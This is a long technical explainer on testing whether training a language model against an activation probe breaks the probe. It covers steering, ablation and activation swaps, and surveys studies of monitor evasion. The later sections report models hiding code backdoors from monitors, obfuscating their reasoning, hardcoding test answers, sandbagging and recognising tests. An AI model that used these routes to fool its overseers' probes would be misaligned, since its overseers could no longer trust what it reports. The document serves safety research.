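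Post-training improved the models' answers on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the AUROC of the answers rose from about 0.27 to 1.00 for Apertus 1.5 8B and from about 0.71 to 0.99 for OLMo 2 7B. Probes already separated true from false statements perfectly in all six pretrained models and stayed perfect throughout, so their scores did not reflect the improvement.

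Another experiment tested whether the training data determine how a model uses what it represents. The researcher fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of who wrote a news text. With the added judgements, the AUROC of the model's answers rose from about 0.48 to 0.94 on newspaper segments from other sources. On chat messages it fell from about 0.51 to 0.34, even though probes decoded authorship in them about as well as before. The model had learnt to rely on features that mark AI writing in news but seem to indicate human writing in these chats. Its answers on individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a probe fitted on news in the original model, compared with 0.04 after fine-tuning with random labels.

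None of these models was trained against a probe, so the study doesn't show how often a readout reward has this effect. It does show that the answers can get much better or much worse while the probe stays almost unchanged.

### Steering at several strengths

Steering measures the second factor in the formula, the response of the later layers. The developer should run it in five steps on both models:

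1. Choose the directions. They should include the original probe's weights, the difference between class averages in the starting model, and the same difference in the trained model, in case training has rotated the concept.
2. Measure how much each model's activations vary along each direction within a class. Strengths expressed in these spreads are comparable between the two models, even if training has changed the scale of the activations.
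3. Add the vector at the probe's layer while the model answers a fixed set of prompts, at strengths such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 spreads in both directions, and also run the model without it.
4. At each strength, record the rate of the behaviour by the gold measure, the share of incoherent answers and the score on a capability benchmark.
5. Repeat everything with random directions, and with a direction that is known to affect the answer.

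The test needs random directions as controls because any large enough push changes the output. *Represented but misread* compared each direction with 100 controls. Half were random directions within the part of activation space that varies most, and half were differences between random halves of the same class. It matched the controls to each direction first by length and then by number of spreads. It treats the second comparison as fairer because controls of equal length often moved the activations far outside their normal range. With 100 controls, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, which is too large to remain significant after correcting for many layers and models.

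The direction known to affect the answer is a positive control, which shows whether the test could have detected an effect. The study used the direction along which the model's answers vary. It beat control directions of equal length in 21 of 25 tests, but beat those of equal spread in only 16. Where the positive control fails, a null result for the concept direction is weak evidence that the concept no longer drives behaviour.

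The study's results for negated statements show that steering can reveal a change that a probe misses. In OLMo 2, a step of two spreads along the truth direction changed the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.09 before supervised fine-tuning, no more than random directions did, and by 1.07 afterwards. In Apertus, the effect went from −0.14, also within the range of the controls, to 0.36. The probe was perfect in both models, before and after fine-tuning. However, in both pretrained models the positive control beat only one of the two sets of controls, so the null results there are weak evidence that steering had no effect.

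A steering test can also be circular. The study steered at the last token, where the model has almost finished forming its answer. The size of the steering effect there had a correlation of 0.91 with the difference in answers without steering, so the test mostly repeated what the answers had already shown. A developer should steer at earlier layers or at the tokens that the probe scores.

### A worked dose-response example

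Suppose a developer steers both models towards dishonesty on the same prompts and collects 200 outputs in each condition. The table gives the share of answers that were dishonest by the gold measure.

| Strength (spreads) | Starting model, dishonesty direction | Starting model, random directions | Trained model, dishonesty direction | Trained model, random directions | Benchmark score kept (both models) |
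|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 1 | 17% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 100% |
| 2 | 31% | 11% | 12% | 11% | 99% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% | 14% | 12% | 96% |
| 8 | 58% | 33% | 35% | 34% | 61% |

At strength 4, steering raises dishonest answers from 10% to 50% in the starting model and from 10% to 14% in the trained one. The standard error of the second rise is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200} + \frac{0.14 \times 0.86}{200}} \approx 0.032,$$

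so its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +10 percentage points. The rise is indistinguishable from zero, and also from the effect of random directions. The developer would need about 1,030 outputs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 4 points.

The drop in the effect is much clearer. The effect fell from 40 points to 4, a drop of 36 points with a 95% interval of about 26 to 46. This direction has therefore lost most of its influence on the answers, but up to a quarter of the original effect could remain.

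Testing only at strength 8 would be misleading. Dishonest answers in the trained model jump to 35% at that strength, but random directions have the same effect, and the model has lost more than a third of its benchmark score. The steady rise in the starting model's dishonest answers from strength 1 to 4, with little loss of capability, is better evidence of a real effect than any single large jump.

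Percentages can also mislead if training has changed the rate of dishonesty without steering, as a successful readout reward should. Steering that raises the rate from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of a dishonest answer by nine. If the trained model lied only 2% of the time and steering still multiplied the odds by nine, its rate would rise to about 16%, an increase of 14 points instead of 40, even though the later layers responded exactly as before. The developer should therefore compare changes in odds. In the earlier example, steering multiplies the trained model's odds by only about 1.5.

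Steering can weaken for reasons other than a lost link between concept and behaviour. If the trained model's own class difference steers it well, the concept's direction has rotated. If steering with an unrelated concept such as sentiment has also weakened, the model may just be harder to steer in general. The matched run shows whether ordinary training also weakens steering.

### Directions that detect a concept but don't control it

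One objection to this test is that the direction that best detects a concept need not be the one the model uses. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how well the same directions could detect a concept and steer responses towards it, using 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. They chose the steering strength separately for each concept and method.

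| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction fitted for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods detected the concepts about equally well, but their steering scores differed more than fivefold. Wu and colleagues also tested features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features. Choosing these features by their AUROC raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. With every method, stronger steering made responses follow instructions less well.

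A probe can read a concept accurately and still be a poor direction for steering. For example, suppose one activation equals the concept plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which leaves only the concept, so its weights are (1, −1). But the concept affects only the first activation. Steering along the probe's weights also changes the second, and later layers may respond to that in unrelated ways. Steering along the difference between class averages, (1, 0), avoids this.

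Adding a direction that detects a concept well can even make the model express that concept less. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, steered individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in three models and for five concepts. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they selected three heads whose direction detected the concept well but pushed behaviour the opposite way. One direction detected wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B with an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding it steadily reduced wealth-seeking answers. Because they searched for such cases, the results don't show how common these directions are, and directions at a whole layer may behave differently.

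They also found a less compute-intensive way to spot inverted directions. After steering one head, they measured whether the activations of later heads moved towards the concept or away from it, using only the prompt and no generated text. The sign of this movement identified inverted directions with 81% accuracy. Reversing the flagged vectors improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

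Running the steering test on the starting model, before training, gives a baseline. If steering along the concept's direction affects that model's behaviour no more than steering along random directions, the test can't later show that training broke the link between the direction and behaviour, and the developer needs another direction. If the direction already shifts behaviour the opposite way from expected, the same reversal in the trained model isn't a sign of damage. The relevant result is the change in steering effect between the two models, measured with the same prompts, controls and strengths.

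### Removing the direction

Steering adds something the model didn't produce. Removal tests whether the model depends on the variation it produces itself. At each token, the developer replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - m)\,u,$$

where $m$ is the average of $u \cdot h$ on neutral text. Every input then has the same value along the direction. Setting that value to zero instead would be simpler, but zero may lie far from anything the model normally produces. Later layers can also write the information back, so the developer should apply the removal at the probe's layer and at every layer after it.

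The measurement should show how strongly the behaviour depends on the concept. For a truth probe, it could be the AUROC of the model's true/false answers, which measures how well they separate true statements from false ones. Suppose removing the probe's direction cuts the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.55 in the starting model but only from 0.95 to 0.93 in the trained one. The trained model's answers then depend little on this direction. If removal does more damage after training, the model relies on the direction more than it did before.

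Random directions of equal length are too weak a control here. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction accounts for almost none of the activations' variation, so removing it barely changes anything. Better controls are directions along which the activations vary about as much as along $u$, such as differences between class averages for unrelated labels. Capability scores are also needed, because a removal that damages the model's language in general will also change its answers about the concept.

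The choice of direction matters even more for removal than for steering. In the example with two activations, removing the probe's direction (1, −1) makes the probe's score constant but doesn't delete the concept. Half of it stays in the first activation and half moves to the second, so a later layer that adds the two gets the same sum as before. Removing the difference between class averages makes the two averages equal, so no linear score can have a different average for each class. A developer can check that the removal worked by fitting a new probe on the altered activations.

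Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues described a version of this test, called amnesic probing, in 2021. Removing a direction can have large effects when it controls the behaviour. *Represented but misread* cites a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that removing a single direction eliminates a chat model's refusals.

### Swapping activations between matched inputs

Swapping uses values that the model produced itself. The developer prepares pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as the same statement in a true and a false version, with the same number of tokens. The procedure is:

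1. Run the model on both inputs and store the activations at the probe's layer.
2. Run the first input again, but replace its activations with those from the second input. Record how far the answer moves towards the answer for the second input.
3. Repeat the run, replacing only the part along the concept direction. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two activation vectors, the new vector is $h_1 + \big(u \cdot (h_2 - h_1)\big)\,u$.
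4. Do the same with control directions, and with pairs that have the same concept label. Swaps between such pairs should hardly change the answer.

The developer should express each effect as a share of the total effect, which is how much the answer changes when the whole input changes. If swapping the concept direction produced 60% of the total effect in the starting model and 5% in the trained one, much less of the information that determines the answer now lies along that direction.

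The size of the effect from step 3 means little without the effect from step 2. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of the activations add up to the effect of swapping everything. If swapping a single direction has more effect than swapping everything, the rest of the activations must push the answer the other way. For example, the direction might move the log-odds by +3 and the rest by −2, so the full swap moves them by only +1.

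A direction trained to have a large effect commonly moves a model's answer further than swapping the entire input does. On film reviews, such a direction in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as the full swap. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the full swap, most of the excess disappeared.

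Comparing two models can be misleading if the developer trains a new direction on each one to change the answer as much as possible. The search may find an effective direction in both, so the trained model would seem to use the concept as much as before even if it had stopped. The direction should instead come from labelled activations, without reference to the answers, and its effect should be no larger than that of swapping the whole activation.

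### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how swapping along one direction can change the answer even if the model normally makes no use of that direction. Let $a$ be a direction that differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output, and let $b$ be one that would change the output but is the same for both inputs. Neither does anything on its own, since swapping $a$ has no consequence and swapping $b$ changes nothing. But suppose the developer swaps along the mixture $v = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. If the inputs differ by $\delta$ along $a$, the new vector is

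$$h_1 + \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = h_1 + \frac{\delta}{2}\,a + \frac{\delta}{2}\,b.$$

The swap pushes the activations by $\delta/2$ along $b$, which neither input would have done, and the answer changes. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in the internal activations of feed-forward blocks, where many directions have no effect on the output. They argue that the residual stream, which most probes read, is less prone to the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute the interpretation of one of Makelov and colleagues' cases.

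The whole swap has no effect in this example because the inputs don't differ along $b$. If a direction changes the answer at a place where the whole swap does not, the developer shouldn't treat that change as evidence that the model uses the concept there. Tanyel and Ayvaz found such places inside the networks they studied when they used directions trained for a large effect.

### Interventions outside the normal range

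Another objection is that a model's response to activations it never produces is weak evidence about its normal behaviour. Even moderate steps can create such activations. In *Represented but misread*, a step of two spreads left only 48% to 77% of the shifted activations within the range that the unsteered texts covered. The developer can report this share at every strength and base conclusions on the smallest strength that worked in the starting model. Swapping reduces the problem, but a swap along one direction can still create a combination of values that no real input produces.

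Swapping activations between the starting model and the trained model, instead of between two inputs, helps locate a change. Activations from one usually work in the other because the second was trained from the first. *Represented but misread* used this to find where supervised fine-tuning had changed the authorship judgements of Apertus and OLMo 2. Halfway through the network, replacing the text tokens' activations in one version with those from the other hardly changed the answers. Replacing the activations of the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference in answers. By that layer, the difference lay in how the models used the text to answer.

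The results for negated statements were different. In OLMo 2, the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, so fine-tuning had changed the representation too. In Apertus, the equivalent activations transferred at most 23% at any layer. A developer who trains with a readout reward could use the same test to see whether training had changed the activations that the probe scores or what the model does with them afterwards. Mixed models can also behave unlike either of the models they combine, as in a related test where the first eight layers of the fine-tuned Apertus, joined to the remaining layers of the pretrained one, gave worse answers than either original model.

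### What a null effect shows

The three tests can disagree because they depend on different factors. Steering measures how the later layers respond, and the probe measures how far apart the classes are. Swapping along the direction depends on both, as does removal.

| Probe's AUROC | Steering effect | Swapping effect | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | As before | As before | The concept still affects the answers through this direction |
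| High | Much weaker | Much weaker | The concept is decodable, but the later layers respond less to it |
| Low | As before | Much weaker | The later layers would still respond, but the concept no longer moves the activations this way |

A penalty on the probe's score might produce the pattern in the last row. If the gold labels show that the behaviour has improved, this pattern may be a sign that training succeeded. If the behaviour hasn't changed, the model is producing it in a way that this direction no longer detects, and a monitor that uses the probe would miss it.

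A null effect in the trained model supports the claim that training weakened the link if the same intervention worked in the starting model and in the matched run, the positive control still works, and the confidence interval excludes an effect of the original size. Even then, the result applies only to that direction, at those layers and tokens, on those prompts. Makelov and colleagues mention two ways a model can use a concept without responding to such a test. It may represent the concept in more than one place, or it may have backup components that become active only when something disturbs the usual route. The intervention may also have no effect because the behaviour's rate is already at its limit. If the trained model never lies on the test prompts, removing a direction that promotes lying can't lower the rate further, so the developer needs prompts on which it still lies sometimes.

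## Judging which failures the checks would miss

A trained model can pass every check in the previous sections and still have a broken readout, because each check detects only some failures. Before trusting passing results, a developer needs to know which failures all the checks would miss.

### Seven failures against five checks

Two failures in the table come from the testing, not the model: a labelling error that affects both the reward and the evaluation, and a check that the developer has already used to choose between runs. "Catches" means that the result would change and point to the cause. "Partly" means that the result would change without pointing to the cause, or would change only under the stated condition.

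| Failure | Labelled behaviour | Readout and gold curves | Original probe on trained model | Held-out and refitted probes | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Partly: miss rate rises | Partly: gap opens | Catches: hit rate falls, AUROC holds | Misses: AUROC ignores a shift | Misses: later layers respond as before |
| Rotation | Partly: miss rate rises | Partly: gap opens | Partly: AUROC falls if the angle is large | Catches: refitted probe recovers | Partly: old direction steers less |
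| Concept no longer decodable | Partly: miss rate rises | Partly: gap opens | Partly: looks like rotation | Catches, if the refit is sound | Partly: swapping has less effect |
| Decodable but unused | Partly: behaviour changes, cause hidden | Partly: gold reward stalls | Misses: AUROC holds | Misses: AUROC holds | Catches: steering weakens |
| Behaviour outside the labels | Misses, unless new labels cover it | Misses: same labels | Misses: stored text predates it | Misses: same labels | Misses: same measure of behaviour |
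| Labelling error shared by reward and evaluation | Misses, unless a second source supplies labels | Misses: gold shares the error | Misses: AUROC uses the same labels | Partly: if a held-out probe had other labels | Misses: same measure of behaviour |
| Check already used for selection | Partly: with unused labels | Partly: with unused labels | Misses: it supplied the reward | Partly: with an unused probe | Partly: with unused prompts |

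Each of the first four failures shows up in at least one check, but no single check catches all four. An offset is easy to overlook because a refitted probe sets its own threshold. *Honesty Is a Race* reports results for both a probe refitted at every checkpoint and a frozen probe at its original threshold, and only the frozen probe could have exposed the shift in the paper's bluffing models.

The rows about labels describe the worst failures, because all five checks can miss a behaviour that the labels don't cover. Every AUROC needs labels, and the developer also uses the gold measure to judge whether an intervention changed behaviour.

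*Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which tends to make models misbehave on unrelated questions too, and then on ordinary helpful and harmless conversations. Training on more of these conversations lowered the rate of misaligned answers to standard test questions. In one experiment that rate was 0.1%, but misaligned answers still appeared, though rarely, when the prompt resembled the original training data. A developer with labels only for the standard questions would have concluded that the problem was fixed.

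The test setting can have the same effect. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an Anthropic method that translates activations into text. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations showed Claude Opus 4.6 recognising a test more than 5% of the time. In most of those 10, its written reasoning hardly ever mentioned a test. The translations may contain errors, and they don't prove that recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. But in a separate study of OpenAI models, removing such recognition from the written reasoning raised the rate of covert actions, so labels collected in obvious tests may be too favourable.

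A study of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, illustrates how a check can miss a failure if it shares a labelling error with training. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports that one team trained a model to give plausible wrong answers, and another tried to recover its real ability using a weaker model as supervisor. Reinforcement learning on the supervisor's judgements raised the reward but not accuracy, and almost no run made real progress on olympiad mathematics. If the same supervisor had also evaluated the results, all of these runs could have looked successful.

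A few trusted labels would expose a large error in the supervisor's marking. If the supervisor marks 90% of answers as correct but only 20% are, the chance that seven or more of ten randomly chosen answers are correct is less than one in a thousand. Leaving out gold labels on the trained model's own outputs, from a source that had no part in the reward, is therefore the most serious omission, because nothing else in the table makes up for them. Without the interventions, no check would identify a concept the model no longer uses, but labelled behaviour would still show any resulting harm.

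### Testing a model against training on the test

A check can also fail because training used it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises a March 2025 post in which Matt MacDermott argued for keeping some checks out of training. Suppose a developer has 100 ideas for training a model, and 10 of them would produce an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Nine of the 10 aligned models pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer tries ideas at random, discards every model that fails and keeps the first that passes, which takes between five and six training runs on average.

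The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. MacDermott expects the chance of alignment would then stay near 10%. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get round, so that every misaligned model that fails has a neighbour with almost the same weights that is also misaligned but passes. Training would find that neighbour, and nearly every model would then pass, aligned or not. MacDermott grants that this is a judgement about how training behaves, not a mathematical result.

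The calculation is easier to extend with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how informative a pass is. In the example the ratio is 9, so a pass moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:1. MacDermott also gives a weaker case, in which 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. Reserving the test then raises the chance that the idea worked from 1% to only about 2%.

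A reply on the same forum objects that training on a test changes both the share of aligned models and the test's likelihood ratio. Suppose training makes the test useless, with a ratio of 1, but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. A single run then gives a 60% chance of an aligned model, compared with 50% in MacDermott's example. With a useless test, training does better than that example whenever it raises the share above 50%. If the test kept a ratio of 3 after training, the share would only have to exceed 25%. The reply also considers a test that becomes worse than useless because training has made misaligned models more likely to pass than aligned ones.

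In the harmlessness experiments, training against a frozen probe left most of the harmful behaviour in place, as MacDermott would predict, while training against a continuously updated probe removed most of it, which fits the reply. Those runs were short, and the models had no incentive to hide anything.

Both calculations also treat the training ideas as independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has a 10% chance, and a model that passes after two failures has about a 1% chance. A developer who reports a pass should therefore also report how many runs failed before it.

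### How repeated selection uses a check up

Even a reserved check is likely to pass a broken run if it is used on enough of them. If the check wrongly passes 10% of broken runs, the chance that at least one passes is 65% with 10 broken runs and 88% with 20.

The damage is greater when later runs build on earlier ones that passed. A broken run that passes usually has a fault that the check can't detect, and runs that copy its data and settings are likely to have the same fault. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being sound after passing once. Passing a second check with the same error rates and independent errors would raise this to 90%. If a close copy of the model passed the same check, the chance might stay at 50%. MacDermott accepts that real validation is partly a search of this kind, but argues that validation overfits far less than training does.

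Published papers differ in how carefully they guard against this. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* chose its probes' layers and thresholds on a development set and used the held-out set only after fixing those choices. *How to train your model organism* (2026) ran two tools for reading activations at two or three layers each and reported the best score. It did this to replicate an earlier study, but a developer who copied the procedure for a final check would overstate what the tools can detect.

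Signals can also leak into training by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the written reasoning of some Claude models to the oversight signal. One error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A simple precaution is to replace the reserved check's scores with random numbers in a short trial run and confirm that the rewards in the log don't change.

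A check can weaken even if it is kept out of training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that models trained against a monitor that checked only their final answers could still learn to write harmless-looking reasoning. The models learned to produce safe-looking answers, and this carried over to their reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning also made safe-looking answers more likely, so training reinforced it. A held-out probe could lose accuracy in the same way, because training changes the weights of the network it reads.

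### Checks that miss the same failures

Using several checks helps only to the extent that they miss different failures. If two checks each miss a share $m$ of failures, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

If each check misses 20% of failures ($m = 0.2$) and the misses are independent, both checks miss 4% of failures. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both checks miss $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 12\%$. The second check then misses 60% of the failures the first one missed, compared with 20% of failures overall.

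Adding more checks may not help much if they tend to miss the same failures. Suppose each check misses 20% of failures, and that the checks always agree on half of all failures and give independent results on the other half. Two checks together would then miss 12% of failures, and three would miss 10.4%. No number of further checks could bring this below 10%, because every check misses that same 10%. If the checks were independent on all failures, five would miss only 0.03%.

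Experiments in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggest that monitors with very different inputs can have few misses in common. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code while avoiding detection. When the monitor was given only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors, and when the monitor was given only the reasoning, the model used that reasoning to persuade it that the code was harmless. When trained against both monitors at once, the model could not use its reasoning to hide more backdoors without alerting the reasoning monitor. The experiments covered one model and one task, and a more capable model might find a strategy that evades both monitors.

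The checks in the table differ less from one another than these two monitors do. The original, held-out and refitted probes all read activations and are often trained on the same labels, so their misses are probably strongly correlated. A person who relabels outputs shares fewer errors with them than another probe would. Estimating the correlation requires data on known failures, which a developer seldom has unless someone creates the failures.

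### Planting failures on purpose

A developer can build models whose readout they have broken themselves, mix them with sound ones and count how many the checks catch. Different failures need different recipes:

- For an offset or a rotation, the developer edits the weights to shift or turn the activations at the probe's layer and reverses the change just above it. Behaviour stays the same, so an alarm about worse behaviour would be false.
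- To produce a gamed probe, the developer trains the model with a gradient through a frozen probe, as in the harmlessness experiments, and keeps a checkpoint where the score has improved much more than the behaviour.
- For a shared labelling error, the developer flips the labels of one recognisable kind of output, such as sarcastic insults, in both the reward data and the evaluation data. The correct labels stay sealed until the end.
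- To plant behaviour outside the labels, the developer trains the model to misbehave only on prompts with some unusual feature, like the coding prompts in *Conditional misalignment*.

Whoever runs the checks should not know which models are broken. Suppose the checks flag 32 of 40 broken models and eight of 40 sound ones. If about 10% of real training runs break the readout, a flagged run has a 31% chance of being broken and an unflagged one a 2.7% chance. Catching 32 out of 40 could still mean that the checks caught every broken model from three recipes but only two of the ten from the fourth. The results also give a rough estimate of how often the checks miss the same models. If one check missed ten models and a second check missed six of those ten, the second check's miss rate on such cases could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so a useful estimate needs more than 40 planted failures.

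The largest public set of planted failures concerns hidden behaviour, not readouts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

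With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, a helper model that writes many varied prompts for the target to continue as plain text, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter activations helped less. On document-trained models with the milder training against confessing, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models trained with example conversations they made almost no difference. One tool, which steers the model towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

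The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on the document-trained models with the milder training, but its advantage mostly disappeared on conversation-trained models with the stronger training. A catch rate from one kind of planted failure may therefore be a poor guide to another. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, because the scoring ignores the nine wrong guesses. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed for false alarms in a smaller exercise, for which one of its teams trained five models. Some underperformed on purpose and others were decoys, and both kinds could have distracting quirks such as switching languages.

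Planted failures can show that a check is weak, but a check that catches all of them may still miss others, because training against a readout may produce failures that nobody thought to plant.

### Training against one detector and measuring the rest

A forum comment proposes a more realistic version. A researcher would take several methods for detecting misbehaviour in AuditBench's models, train against one, and measure how much less the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the remaining misbehaviour. Repeating this for each method would fill a grid, with the method trained against in the rows and the method used for evaluation in the columns. The off-diagonal entries would show which methods still work after training against each of the others. With five methods, 14 behaviours and three seeds, the grid would need 210 training runs.

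Nobody seems to have published this experiment, but AuditBench did part of it. It trained models to resist questions designed to extract a confession, then tried other tools on them. According to Anthropic, models trained on documents at first confessed on over 50% of held-out prompts, and stronger training reduced this to under 2%. But AuditBench deliberately preserved the hidden behaviour, so the results can't show whether training against a detector ever removes it.

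Wehner and Fritz come closest for readouts. They tested held-out probes after training against a toxicity probe, but all their probes were linear, at one layer, with labels from one classifier. They expect probe rewards to have more of an advantage for deception or reward hacking, where an output classifier fails, but they have tested neither. The *Obfuscation Atlas*, a study from the research group FAR summarised in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, did test reward hacking. Its models learned to hardcode the answers to coding tests during training that penalised them using deception probes fitted on other kinds of data. Some models changed their activations until the probes stopped firing, and others justified the cheating in their answers. Training produced honest models when both the penalty and the limit on drift from the starting model were strong enough.

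These studies show that the outcome depends on the settings, but none compares enough different detectors to predict which would survive training against a readout in a new model.

### Whether passed checks can justify the training

Researchers who agree on most of this evidence still disagree about whether to train on a model's internals. Zvi takes the strictest position in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, arguing that developers should train only on the final output, never on the method the model used or the technique for inspecting that method. Developers rely on the inspection technique to find out that a model is misbehaving, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some aligned thoughts and some unaligned ones that are harder to detect.

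Another critic says that a developer who trains against a detector and sees the problem disappear will mostly not know whether they removed the problem or only the signal it detects. Iterating towards a more robust detector would be very difficult, since each attempt can look like a success. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Bronson Schoen, who considers a held-out detector the central requirement. Schoen worries that developers will assume a technique is safe until somebody proves that it causes hiding, when they ought to show that it doesn't before using it.

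Neel Nanda, a co-author of several studies described earlier, argues that this research is reasonable. All training applies pressure to some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no basic reason to allow training on answers but forbid training on activations. A readout reward also only has to be harder to break than the good behaviour is to learn. If training does break linear probes, he says, non-linear probes or activation oracles may still work. He also says he doesn't yet have a lie detector he trusts, so the test set that critics want to protect may not be very useful today. But he doesn't know whether using this kind of training on frontier models would be net positive.

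Nanda is more worried about probes that the developer refits during training than about frozen ones, because refitting puts repeated pressure on the model to make a concept undetectable. The harmlessness experiments haven't shown this so far, since new probes fitted after training with refitted ones were about as accurate as before. But those experiments trained small models for a short time. Frozen probes also changed the behaviour much less than refitted ones did.

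Steven Byrnes (2026) takes a position between these in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He agrees that the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. He makes an exception for systems that keep beliefs and desires in separate parts that learn in different ways, as he thinks the human brain does. A reward computed from the beliefs would then change only the desires, so no gradient would directly undermine the readout. In February 2026 he added the correction that, if the system already has a plan for deceiving people without setting off the alarm and tries it by chance, the reward will make that deception more common.

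A readout from a frozen copy of the starting model has a similar advantage and the same weakness, since training can still reinforce any output that the copy scores wrongly. Byrnes's argument offers only limited support for today's readout rewards because it relies on separating beliefs from desires, and in a language model the same weights produce both the knowledge and the behaviour.

Goodfire, the most prominent company on the other side, presents interpretability as a way to see and then change what each piece of training data would teach a model. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (November 2026) describes a test in which models solved mathematics puzzles with the answers in a file they had been told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to look almost every time, and Goodfire used a probe to penalise this. It is easy to verify without a probe whether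 a model opened the file, so the experiment is a good way to check whether the readout was accurate. Goodfire has tried the method only on models about 1/300 the size of frontier systems. It expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, but they may also have more ways to avoid a probe.

The critics' objection is much weaker when a developer can measure the behaviour without the model's internals. Human reviewers can check whether a claim is false or a response is toxic, so a developer can tell whether the fault is gone. In such cases a readout reward mainly saves money, as when probes replaced hundreds of thousands of dollars of web searches for Prasad and colleagues. The objection is hard to answer for deception, where a developer has the most to gain from reading activations but people dispute the labels.

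Research on unlearning shows that a test can make a model appear to have lost knowledge it still has. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap examined 23 public models that other researchers had trained to forget information useful for cyberattacks. On a standard set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had got right. In some of them, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the answers back, whereas restoring random neurons had almost no effect.

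The critics can cite this as a case where removing the signal was mistaken for removing the fault. But Shone and Dunlap did detect the difference, using a measurement that the unlearning methods hadn't targeted. They had an answer key and the original model's correct answers for comparison, which a developer working on deception usually lacks. Passed checks can therefore justify training on a readout if an independent gold measure exists, the checks have caught planted failures of several kinds, and training stays within what the labels cover. No such gold measure exists yet for deliberate deception in a capable model.

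### When to continue, refit, roll back or stop

The developer should write the rules down before training, with numerical thresholds that the planned set of gold labels is large enough to detect.

- Continue while the gold measure improves on fresh outputs, the share of bad outputs at each readout score stays close to its starting value, and reviewers find no new kind of bad output. The labels must come from a source that did not supply the reward.
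- Refit if the gold labels confirm that the behaviour has improved but the original probe no longer works on the trained model. After an offset, a new threshold is enough. If the developer also wants to use the new probe as a reward, they should first set aside another held-out probe and fresh labels, because further training will start to use up the old ones.
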